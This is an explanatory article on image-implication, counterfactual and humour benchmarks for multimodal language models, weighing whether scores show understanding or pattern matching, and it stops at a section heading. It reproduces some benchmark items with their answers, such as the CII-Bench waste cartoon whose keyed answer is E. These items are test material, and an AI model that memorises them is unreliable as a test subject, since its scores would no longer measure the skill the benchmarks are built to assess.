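# Image implication and counterfactual reasoning benchmarks for multimodal language models, and whether they separate understanding from pattern matching

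## What do these benchmarks test, and what would count as understanding?

A multimodal language model, which many papers call a vision-language model or an MLLM, takes images, and sometimes video, as input along with text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, to compare these models. Most visual benchmarks test what a picture shows, such as how many people are in it, what colour the car is, or which word is on the sign. A smaller group contains questions about what a cartoon or poster implies, about what would follow if the scene were different, or about doctored pictures that contradict common knowledge. Their designers hope that a model cannot do well on them by matching familiar patterns and has to work out the answer from the image.

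In the usual model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connector converts those numbers into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model, which is by far the largest part and has already been trained on a vast amount of text, then writes the answer. *II-Bench* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts of the open models it tested, and in LLaVA-1.6-34B the language model accounts for about 34 billion of the 34.8 billion parameters. The breakdown for closed models such as GPT-4o is not public.

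A model brings a great deal of textual knowledge to every picture. This knowledge gives it a *prior*, which is what it expects from its training before it uses the image. One older benchmark includes the question "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", and a system that has only read about giraffes can safely answer no. The language model also affects scores on harder visual questions. On *NaturalBench* (2024), a set of questions about ordinary photographs, the Qwen2-VL models share one type of image encoder, and accuracy rose from 74.1% with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters to 79.9% with one of 72 billion. The larger language model may guess better from its prior, or it may reason better about what the encoder delivers, and we can't determine which from the score alone.

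### Implied meanings, changed premises and altered pictures

*Image implication* is a meaning that an image conveys without depicting it literally, such as a metaphor, a criticism or a joke. For example, a drawing of a man with a smartphone chained to his ankle in place of a prisoner's iron ball implies that he is captive to his phone, which a list of the objects in the drawing would not capture. For *II-Bench*, 50 students collected and annotated 1,222 illustrations, memes, comics, posters and other images with implied meanings, and marked metaphor in 955 of them. Understanding such an image takes knowledge of conventions, such as a ball and chain standing for imprisonment, as well as sight. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because the textual knowledge that might let a model guess the answer is also necessary for working it out properly.

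The word "counterfactual" has two senses in this literature. A *counterfactual premise* is a supposition in the question that changes the scene shown. In an example from *What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023), a picture shows cats, some of them on a television screen, and the question is how many cats there would be if the TV was off. A model has to identify the cats on the screen and leave them out of the count. A *counterfactual image* is a picture altered to contradict common knowledge, such as a photograph of a dog with a fifth leg. The question can then be as simple as "How many legs does this dog have?"

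Counterfactual premises and counterfactual images make opposite demands. When a question changes the premise, the right answer departs from what the picture shows, and general knowledge helps, such as knowing what happens to the cats when the television is turned off. When the image itself is counterfactual, the right answer is exactly what the picture shows, and general knowledge gets in the way. A model that always reported the visible scene would do well on altered pictures and badly on changed premises, so a single "counterfactual reasoning" score that mixed the two would mean very little. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish their usage from an older one, in which a counterfactual test set might be full of green bananas when the bananas in the model's training data were mostly yellow. Those questions don't ask the model to suppose anything, and the bananas are unusual only relative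 to the training data.

### A standard that a test can apply

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether language models understand anything. The book gives an example close to image implication. If a reference praises a colleague only for always being on time, current models can infer that the colleague is not held in high regard. Sceptics who doubt that this inference shows understanding cite John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following rules. Stevan Harnad recast the worry in 1990 as the symbol-grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary only gets from symbols to more symbols, and at some point the symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perception.

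A multimodal model seems to have that connection because it takes images as input, though this does not show that a given answer depended on the image. Recent epistemology, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) summarises it, adds a further demand by treating understanding as seeing why things are as they are. A system could produce correct outputs without grasping why they are correct.

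No benchmark can settle this. What a benchmark can do is replace "understanding" with conditions on behaviour:

- The answer changes when the relevant evidence changes.
- It stays the same when only irrelevant wording changes.
- The ability carries over to unfamiliar cases.

If a model understands the drawing of the chained man, its interpretation should change when the phone is swapped for a wine bottle, but not when the question is rephrased or the options are shuffled. It should also be able to interpret a metaphor that no cartoonist has used before, or at least do so about as well as people do. This is an operational standard, and meeting it would not refute Searle's argument that producing the right outputs is not sufficient for understanding.

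The first two conditions come from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied them to language models as "directional expectation" tests, where an edit should push the output in a known direction, and "invariance" tests, where an edit should leave it unchanged. In late 2019, they tried both on Google's commercial service for rating text as positive or negative, and found two faults that ordinary accuracy figures had not revealed. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not affect the rating, but it did in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should never make the rating more positive, but the rating became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

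*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to images as well as text. In one example, a caption correctly describes two similar chow dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three" makes the caption false, as does substituting a similar picture that it doesn't fit. The edits are small so that any superficial cues in the original item remain while the right answer changes. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly. Gardner and colleagues say these tests have "negative predictive power", meaning that failure reveals a problem, but success on a handful of edits doesn't rule one out, because nobody can write every possible edit.

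Whether a model's success carries over to unfamiliar cases matters because the model may be relying on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines these as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. For a benchmark, a *shortcut* is any cue that yields the right answer without the inference that its designers wanted to test. A model's prior often acts as a shortcut, but the two are different. The expectation that giraffes are not black is a prior, and it becomes a shortcut only when the benchmark's answers happen to agree with it.

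Chess offers an unusually clear example of a skill failing to carry over to unfamiliar cases, although it involves no images. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on 500 well-known opening positions, 500 reached by random legal moves, and 500 with the pieces scattered at random. The rules of movement are the same in all of them. In March 2026, at its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the intermediate ones and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, though these include some answers in a faulty format, which counted as illegal. In tests in autumn 2025, more reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal, but its average loss per move shrank faster in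 familiar positions than in scattered ones. As a result, its loss in scattered positions went from about 16 times its loss in familiar ones to about 25 times. Scattered positions may also be inherently harder, and the study has no human players for comparison. The illegal moves are stronger evidence than the losses, because checking legality is the same bounded procedure in every position.

### Why change the usual conditions?

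The argument for counterfactual tests is that a memorised answer fails when the conditions that made it correct change. The best-known demonstration is a text-only study by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), whose results are now out of date as a measure of models but whose design is still the template for much of this work. *Reasoning or Reciting?* treats a task as a function *f<sub>w</sub>* that turns an input *x* into an output under a set of conditions *w*. Ordinary arithmetic assumes base 10. If *w* changes to base 9, the procedure for adding and carrying stays the same but the answers differ. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. A model that only remembers base-10 sums should fail here, even though a general method of addition should still work.

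They built 11 such tasks, including programming in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Each came with a comprehension check, a much easier question to test whether the model had registered the new conditions. For base 9, the check was to name the number after a given one.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 100% of two-digit additions right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6%. It passed 90% of the base-9 comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the instruction explains little of the gap. Familiarity explains more, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which appear more often in text, than in bases 9 and 11, which are numerically closer to 10.

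Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 is slightly harder than base 10, because its sums run to more digits on average, and add that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. The training text may also contain some of the changed conditions, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one. Still, GPT-4 did more than recite. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4%, and it performed better than chance on most tasks under changed conditions. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist in one model.

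Models have since improved at this arithmetic. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models eventually solved every base-10 addition. In base 7, even the smallest, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32. On average, 40% of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved, the highest share for any combination of base and operation in the study.

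The same design works with pictures. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed a phrase or so in simple puzzles to make 158 text pairs and 57 image pairs. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the original text problems and 29.9% on the altered ones. On the image problems, it fell from 90.2% to 18.6%. Telling the model that the wording was correct raised its scores on the altered problems only to 41.0% and 23.5%, so mistaking the changes for typing errors probably explains only part of the fall. The size of the fall should still be discounted somewhat, because Yan and colleagues chose original puzzles that models already solved.

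### Chance level, blind score and pair accuracy

*Chance level* is the accuracy of random guessing. It is 50% for a yes/no question and 16.7% for a question with six options, the format *II-Bench* uses. A score of 60% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on yes/no questions, but a little over half of the way on six-option questions.

Random guessing is also a poor stand-in for a model that does not look. In an early visual question set, according to *NaturalBench*, the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a..." was yes 87% of the time, so a system that always said yes would have scored 87% on them. The better baseline is the *blind score*, which is accuracy on a visual benchmark when the image is withheld. For *HumanVQA* (2026), researchers put 960 items to each model twice, once with the picture and once with no picture or a plain grey one. Accuracy was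 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. The weakest model can thus have gained at most 8 points from seeing the pictures, while the strongest gained at least 34. (For one Gemini model the blind run used a newer version, so its two figures are not strictly comparable.)

*Pair accuracy* is the share of matched item pairs in which a model answers both items correctly. Take two similar photographs and one yes/no question whose answer is yes for the first and no for the second. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same reply gets 50% of the items, which looks like guessing, and 0% of the pairs. A coin flip also gets 50% of the items but ½ × ½ = 25% of the pairs. *NaturalBench* has this structure, with some two-option questions besides the yes/no ones:

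| Who answers | Single items correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same reply | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 25% |
| BLIP-2 with a 3-billion-parameter language model (2023) | 56.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 86.1% | 73.4% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% |

BLIP-2 scores above chance on single items but well below chance on pairs, as one would expect from a model that mostly repeats one answer whichever photograph it gets. o3's pair accuracy is much closer to what its single-item accuracy of 0.861 would produce if its mistakes were unrelated (0.861 squared is about 0.74).

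A model that fails a pair may still have detected the difference between the photographs. A second scoring method compared the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to each answer, and set the cut-off so that its two replies had to differ. Its pair accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. Part of that gain comes from the rule itself, which builds in the fact that the answers are opposite and raises chance accuracy from 25% to 50%. But the result suggests that GPT-4o often registered the difference and that a bias towards one reply, such as "yes", then overrode it.

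What the two items in a pair share also matters. *VLM2-Bench* (2025) keeps the pictures fixed and pairs a true statement about them with a false one, again with chance at 25%. This catches a model that answers yes to everything, but not one whose prior happens to favour the true statement, because such a model can get both items right without using the pictures. When the question stays fixed and the picture changes, a model that ignores the picture has no basis for changing its answer.

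## How well do models infer what an image implies?

Most of the evidence on image implication comes from two benchmarks by overlapping groups of researchers. Liu and colleagues released the English-language *II-Bench* in June 2024. *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) then introduced *CII-Bench*, a harder test that uses pictures from the Chinese internet. Models from 2024 scored far above chance on both benchmarks but clearly below people. The best scores have since risen, but the tests of the newest models are small and have technical problems, so it is hard to say how much of the gap remains.

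### Building II-Bench and CII-Bench

Liu and colleagues built *II-Bench* from 20,150 images from illustration websites, which they filtered in three stages. First, an algorithm compared the images pixel by pixel and removed duplicates and close variants. Text-recognition software then measured how much of each image was writing, and the team dropped any image over a set limit. If a cartoon's caption states its moral, a question about the cartoon tests reading more than inference. Finally, people removed images with no implied meaning. Fewer than 2,000 remained, and the finished benchmark has 1,222.

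Annotators labelled each image with its type, subject area, emotional tone, rhetorical devices and difficulty for people, and wrote an explanation of what it implies. They also wrote one to three questions per image, each with one right option and five wrong ones, called *distractors*. Of the 1,434 questions, 35 are used for development and as worked examples. The annotators rated 708 images as easy and 129 as hard. Options average 14 words, so the six options for a question total more than 80 words on average, which a model can compare without using the image.

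For *CII-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues used the same three stages to narrow 17,695 images down to 698, and wrote 800 questions about them. Two annotators worked on each image, and at least five people validated each question. Traditional culture accounts for 130 of the images, including classical paintings. On both benchmarks, the right answer is an agreed interpretation, which is more open to dispute than a count of objects.

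### A cartoon and its six options

One cartoon in *CII-Bench* shows a dense crowd under a banner, which a helicopter and a crane are holding up together. The writing on the banner announces a mass signing by ten thousand people against extravagance and waste. Shortened and translated, the options are:

- **A.** Modern technology and tradition are joining forces against waste, and the crowd symbolises unity.
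- **B.** The two machines represent different kinds of strength coming together against waste, with enthusiastic public support.
- **C.** Information is exploding, yet useful information is getting harder to find and understand.
- **D.** The helicopter stands for government support and the crane for grassroots effort, in an event to make people more careful with resources.
- **E.** The cartoon satirises unreasonable behaviour that has grown out of opposition to waste.
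- **F.** The cartoon praises people for working together towards a shared goal.

The right answer is E, because an event on this scale is itself a huge waste. A model might choose A, B or D if it lists the objects and attaches a symbolic meaning to each, or F if it takes the scene at face value. C has the critical tone of satire but is about the wrong subject. GPT-4o described the scene correctly but chose A, rejecting E because it saw no leaning towards satire in the picture. Its description contained everything it needed, but it didn't connect the banner's message with the extravagant way of displaying it.

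This question also has a shortcut, because a model could choose E without seeing the picture if it has learned that cartoons usually mock their subjects. Four of the options are approving, and of the two critical ones, only E is about waste, which is also the subject of A, B and D.

Other questions have the opposite weakness, because understanding the picture may not be enough to choose the right answer. In another comic, someone tries repeatedly to put out a candle with a feather. One option praises the character's perseverance and another praises the innovation, and either could mislead a model that defaults to a familiar moral. An option about everyone's right to pursue fashion might mislead one that associates feathers with clothes. But the annotators labelled the comic's tone as negative, and the three remaining options all criticise people who try things blindly. They differ only in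 whether they stress unrealistic ideas, a lack of careful thought, or a failure to consider one's own circumstances.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original *II-Bench* tests, Qwen-VL-MAX scored highest of 20 models, at 74.8%, against a human average of 90.3%. Later in June 2024, Liu and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 80.9%. Zhang and colleagues cite that rise as a reason for building a harder test, *CII-Bench*, on which the same Claude model scored only 54.1% and the best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 64.4%. The human average was also lower, at 78.2%, based on three Chinese PhD students. The best of them scored 81.0%, so even well-educated native speakers disagreed with about a fifth of the official answers. One text-only model scored 32.5% without the pictures, about twice chance, so chance is too low a baseline for judging how well models understand the images.

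Neither project's public leaderboard lists a model newer than 2024. The most recent scores come from Zhang and Niu (2025), in *Let Androids Dream*, whose updated version includes models from 2026. The main purpose of their paper is to present a prompting method, but they also tested models without it. These are the results on the full benchmarks:

| Who answers | *II-Bench* | *CII-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
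| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 72.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 80.9% | 54.1% |
| InternVL3-78B (2025) | 78.2% | 64.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet (2026) | 81.0% | 64.5% |
| People, on average | 90.3% | 78.2% |
| Best person | 98.2% | 81.0% |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet did no better on *II-Bench* than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about two years earlier. On *CII-Bench* it scored about ten points higher than its predecessor, but only matched the best model of 2024. Ambiguous questions may put a practical limit on scores, but they can't fully explain the models' scores, because one person got 98.2% on *II-Bench*.

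Zhang and Niu also tested newer models on a hand-picked subset of 50 English and 50 Chinese questions. In September 2026 they ran the following models through a relay, a third-party service that passes requests on to each company's model:

| Model | English subset | Chinese subset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, thinking mode | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84% | 82% |
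| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 76% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 52% | 52% |

These scores are unreliable. With 50 questions, a score of 88% is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 94%. Zhang and Niu could not verify which model versions the relay served, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. The clearest reason for doubt is that GPT-4o scored 74% on the English questions in their original run but 52% through the relay, and they could not identify the cause. If the relay lowered other models' scores as much, their true scores are considerably higher.

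The subset is also not representative of the full benchmark. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 64% on its English half, in a run without the relay, compared with 81.0% on the whole of *II-Bench*. Gemini's 88% and the human average of 90.3% therefore don't show that the gap has nearly closed. It has probably narrowed for the strongest models, since several of them beat every 2024 model on the same questions despite the relay. Testing those models on all 1,399 *II-Bench* test questions would settle the matter.

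Zhang and Niu also asked models to state each image's meaning in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers from 1 to 5 against a human explanation. The models ranked differently than they had on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint first on the English multiple-choice questions, averaged 3.06, while Qwen3.8-Max averaged 3.80. The older Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the right English option 72% of the time but averaged only 1.56 for its written answers. Some of these differences may come from the marking, because the instructions called for concise answers about the metaphor alone, while the marking scheme also rewards attention to details, emotions and rhetorical devices.

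To check the marking, 16 people rated a sample of answers. GPT-4o's score was within one point of their average 95.7% of the time, but this is a loose standard, because a marker that gave every answer a 3 would meet it whenever the human average fell between 2 and 4. Large differences in score, such as 1.56 against 3.80, are probably real, but small ones may not be.

### What the models get wrong

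For each benchmark, annotators examined 100 wrong answers from one model and sorted them by cause. The model was GPT-4V for *II-Bench* and GPT-4o for *CII-Bench*. The two teams used different categories, which line up only roughly:

| Cause of the error | GPT-4V, *II-Bench* | GPT-4o, *CII-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Misread metaphor | 36% | – |
| Misread detail or visual element | 21% | 11% |
| Missed or neglected visual detail | 11% | 13% |
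| Neglected writing in the image | – | 23% |
| Surface reading | 15% | 12% |
| Over-inference | – | 25% |
| Faulty reasoning | 12% | – |
| Missing cultural knowledge | – | 16% |
| Refusal or unreadable answer | 5% | – |

A large share of these errors are about what the picture shows rather than what it implies. Misread and missed details make up 32% of GPT-4V's errors. For GPT-4o, misread images, neglected visual elements and neglected writing make up 47%. One *CII-Bench* picture shows a couple kissing, with a tiny figure smoking on a small balcony at the back of the man's head. The annotators take the smoker to represent thought, and the right answer is that too much love leaves no room for thinking alone. GPT-4o reported a figure working a lever and chose the option that love robs people of rational judgement. That interpretation would be sensible if the picture contained a lever, so the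 error came from misreading the image.

Neglected information is the largest category for GPT-4o, at 36%, but Zhang and colleagues found that the model could often answer correctly when asked directly about what it had overlooked. They blame both weak image recognition and poor use of what the model had recognised. The correct answers support the second explanation much better than the first. GPT-4o's results on the paired photographs in *NaturalBench* also support the second explanation.

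In one example, a sign shows a bird crossed out, with a caption that literally forbids "colourful fowl". In Chinese, the phrase sounds like the word for pornography, which is what the sign is really banning. GPT-4o ignored the caption and concluded that the sign prohibited keeping pets. In another example, a woman in an office faces an enormous red tie in the shape of a snake, a comment on male power at work. GPT-4o interpreted the tie as a symbol of the constraints of tradition. Two of the distractors compared the tie to a snake, so the answer options gave the model the clue it had missed, but it dismissed one comparison as far-fetched and the other as off topic.

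Over-inference, which accounts for 25% of the errors, means choosing a more elaborate interpretation than the picture supports. The distractors in *CII-Bench* include both shallow and deep misreadings, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often chose a grand, abstract option over a narrower one that was correct. For example, in a strip from the comic *Father and Son*, a boy spills ink on the carpet and turns the stain into a drawing, and his father eventually joins in. The right answer is that the strip celebrates innocence and curiosity, but GPT-4o chose an option about teaching children discipline through experience. The model seems to favor options that sound like correct answers. Surface reading, the opposite error, accounts for another 12%, so telling the model to look for deeper meanings might reduce surface reading but increase over-inference.

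The percentages deserve some caution. With 100 errors, a figure of 36% has a margin of about nine points either way. GPT-4o was also told to reason step by step, which Zhang and colleagues say encourages over-interpretation, so the 25% may partly result from the prompt. Many errors could also fit more than one category. In one picture, for example, a man holds hands with his wife and his mother. The mother is red, the wife is green, and the man is a mixture of both, which suggests that he is caught in a conflict between them. GPT-4o's answer described only harmony between generations. The annotators attributed this to missing cultural knowledge, presumably because tension between wives and mothers-in-law is a familiar theme in China, but the model also failed to use the colours.

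### Marking descriptions of traditional paintings

Everyday life was the lowest-scoring subject for 11 of the 18 multimodal models and tied for lowest in one more, while traditional culture was lowest for only four. Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at traditional culture because, they said, most models did worst there, which these results contradict. GPT-4o scored 51.8% on traditional culture, only slightly below its 54.1% overall, and people also found the subject difficult. Everyday images may be hard for models because they often depend on puns and current slang, as the bird sign does.

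In their second test of this subject, which was open-ended, GPT-4o described the 130 traditional-culture images and then scored its own descriptions from 1 to 5 against human explanations. A score of 3 requires a full description that identifies and briefly explains the traditional elements. A description with detailed background can earn a 4 even if it gets the painting's implied meaning wrong, and only a 5 requires the correct meaning. GPT-4o averaged 2.71 overall and 2.35 on the hardest images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could observe the surface of the paintings but had great difficulty with their cultural meaning.

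GPT-4o marked its own work, but the marks were low, and those of three PhD students were consistent with them 98% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues don't say how close two marks had to be to count as consistent.) The wording of the task is a bigger concern. The marking scheme gives credit for composition, brushwork, history and philosophy, but a model asked only to describe a painting might leave out much of what it could say about these. A low mark may therefore mean that GPT-4o couldn't identify the painting's meaning or just that it didn't mention it. The multiple-choice questions ask for the meaning directly, and GPT-4o got about half of them right.

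### Do emotion hints reveal weak emotional understanding?

Both teams tried adding a label to the prompt, which gave the image's emotional tone, its subject area or its rhetorical device. They also tried an instruction to reason step by step. Averaging the published results over all the models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Addition to the prompt | *II-Bench*, 20 models | *CII-Bench*, 18 models |
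|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Subject area | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rhetorical device | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Step-by-step instruction | −3.7 | −2.8 |

A label stating the image's emotional tone raised the scores of 16 of 20 models on *II-Bench* and 12 of 18 on *CII-Bench*. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a "notable deficiency" in models' understanding of emotion. The argument is that if a model already grasped the tone, the label would add nothing.

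Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but add another explanation. The options usually include positive, negative and neutral interpretations, so a label lets a model rule some of them out. In the cartoon about waste, a model given the label "negative" could eliminate the four approving options and guess between the remaining two, which would raise the chance level from 16.7% to 50%. It would need to recognise the tone of the sentences, but not understand anything more about the picture.

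Even if the label only helped models eliminate options, the gain still reveals a failure, because a model that had worked out the cartoon's tone could have ruled out the same four options without the label. On some questions, then, models did not use the tone. They may still have been able to recognise it, just as GPT-4o could often describe details that it had neglected. Asking a model to name the tone of each image would test this directly. Giving a model the label and the options without the image would show how much the label helps through the options alone.

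The gains from adding the emotion label are too small to support the claim that models are notably bad at recognising emotion. On *CII-Bench*, the gain of 0.7 points is five or six questions out of 800, and the label slightly lowered the scores of the three best models. If the models of 2024 had been bad at recognising emotion, and the label made wrong answers easy to eliminate, it should have helped much more.

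As a second piece of evidence, Liu and colleagues report that most models did better on images with a positive tone than on negative ones, while people did better on the negative ones. They suspect that the training data leans towards positive emotions. But GPT-4o scored higher on positive images in *II-Bench* (78.6%, against 72.5% on negative ones) and lower on them in *CII-Bench* (51.9% against 56.2%). A general bias towards the positive would not change direction between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of mid-2024, also showed almost no difference in *II-Bench*, with 81.1% on positive images and 80.9% on negative ones.

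### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly didn't help. With three examples, Qwen-VL-Chat fell from 53.4% to 41.1% on *II-Bench*, and InternVL2-40B fell from 57.9% to 41.9% on *CII-Bench*. Each example adds an image and a lot of text, and both teams think the models couldn't handle the extra input. Stronger models were less affected. GPT-4V gained about a point on *II-Bench*, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet on *CII-Bench*, although GPT-4o lost five points there. The large losses are better evidence of difficulty with long prompts containing several images than of difficulty with implied meanings.

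Step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of 16 models on each benchmark, partly because some models wrote out an analysis but didn't name exactly one option, which the scoring software counted as an error. One version of BLIP-2 lost 15.3 points on *II-Bench*, but the share of its answers that the software couldn't read rose by 15.8 points, so its interpretations may not have got worse. GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which followed instructions better, gained 2.5 and 3.1 points on the same benchmark.

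For the rest of the decline, Zhang and colleagues found that some models had the right answer at first but abandoned it after over-interpreting the image. Zhang and Niu describe a comic about a princess and a frog that mocks fairy-tale expectations with a twist. Prompting a model to think step by step led it to recall the usual story and rely more on it, so it answered that princesses can transform frogs.

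Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, should avoid the formatting failures, but it is less clear whether they also avoid over-interpretation. Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) write in *MetaphorStar* that models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro "still struggle" with image metaphor, but the two studies they cite there are the original benchmark papers, which tested neither model.

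The closest thing to a controlled test of whether reasoning helps is a comparison of two versions of Grok-3 (2025) on Zhang and Niu's subset. The reasoning version scored 74% on the English questions and the ordinary version 66%, a difference of four questions out of 50. Both scored 64% on the Chinese questions. When asked to state the meaning in its own words, the reasoning version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one in both languages (3.06 against 3.24 in English and 2.92 against 2.96 in Chinese). These differences are all within the noise, but they are also consistent with reasoning making the model better at eliminating options and no better at interpreting images. Qwen3-VL-Plus reached 88% in English in its thinking mode, and running it with thinking switched off would be a useful next test.

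## What do tests of humour, satire and speaker's intent add?

The scores on *II-Bench* and *CII-Bench* come almost entirely from multiple-choice questions with six options. Understanding jokes, satire and sarcasm also requires inference, and researchers have tested it in more varied ways. Models match captions to cartoons, pick the better of two captions, complete a joke given half of it, or explain the joke. A model that does well in one format can do badly in another. Part of the difference is real, because explaining a joke takes more than recognising one, but part of it comes from faulty labels and unreliable grading.

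### Matching, ranking and explaining cartoons

Every week, *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to suggest one. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned 14 years of these contests into three tasks:

- **Matching:** choose the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five options. The other four were finalists for different cartoons.
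- **Ranking:** choose the better of two captions for the same cartoon, of which only one was a finalist.
- **Explanation:** write a few sentences on why a finalist's caption is funny.

One cartoon shows absurdly large mugs, and its winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" The joke is that so much coffee would need a cow's worth of milk. In the matching task, a model might choose this caption just by associating cows with milk and coffee. That association doesn't help in the ranking task, because the rival caption, "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", also fits the mugs. But ranking depends on predicting other people's taste, which a model could do without being able to explain either joke.

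Each task also has two settings. In the first, called "from pixels", the model gets the cartoon itself. In the second, "from description", it gets text that people wrote about the cartoon, so even a model that cannot process images can take part. If it still fails, poor eyesight is not the reason. These are some of the results, with separate ranking scores for finalists chosen by readers' ratings and by the editors:

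| Who answers | Matching | Ranking, readers' choices | Ranking, editors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| T5-11B, captions only | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| T5-11B, descriptions by an image model | 51.8% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| T5-11B, descriptions by people | 70.8% | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 (May 2023), descriptions by people | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People, looking at the cartoon | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

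Hessel and colleagues trained T5-11B, a text-only model, on the tasks. It gives the cleanest comparison because only its input changes. Better descriptions of the cartoons raised its matching score by 19 points, so roughly that much of its shortfall came from poor image recognition. The remaining 23-point gap to human level comes from inference. On ranking, the cartoon made almost no difference. Given only the captions, T5-11B predicted the editors' choices as well as people who could see the cartoon, so a ranking score of 65% is not evidence that a model understood the cartoon.

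The description setting does not fully separate sight from inference, because the human descriptions also note what is unusual in the scene. In a ranking prompt reproduced in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), the description of a cartoon showing a hot-dog vendor on top of a pyramid adds that this is an odd place for a vendor. Noticing the oddity is often the first step in getting the joke, so the description setting counts some inference as sight and makes the inference problem look smaller than it is.

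Crowd workers compared GPT-4's explanations with ones written by one of the paper's authors, and preferred the human version in 67.7% of cases. GPT-4 worked from the human descriptions and five examples. In the 39 of 130 cases where all three judges chose the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is a complaint about modern architecture. GPT-4 took the hole, rather than the cave, to be the modern architecture. It had read a description of the scene, so this was a failure of inference. However, the judges often disagreed about individual pairs, so the preference for human explanations is clear only on average.

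### Later models on the same cartoons

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, repeated the matching and ranking tasks with newer models:

| Who answers | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 83.3% | 62.9% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 75.1% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), descriptions by people | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 56.0% | 55.6% |
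| People without caption-writing expertise | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| A professional caption writer | 100% | 100% |

Working from the cartoon images, o3 did about as well at matching as GPT-4 did in 2023 from human descriptions. Models have become much better at reading the images, but the best score has barely changed. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), a survey that also ran new tests, reports 82.3% for GPT-4o (2024) and only 61.8% for the much newer Qwen3.5-27B (2026). Neither study tested a leading closed model from 2026 or repeated the explanation task, so nobody has shown whether the newest models explain these cartoons as well as people do.

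The human scores are also less reliable than they look. The 94% for matching came from three people, two of them benchmark authors, while Vural and colleagues' ordinary participants scored 53%. The professional's perfect scores may partly reflect memory of published finalists. On two harder sets of pairs, where readers' ratings of less prominent captions determined the correct answer, the professional scored 60% and 40%. Vural and colleagues attribute these lower scores to a difference in taste between experts and the public, which is also plausible.

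### Detecting, completing and explaining satire

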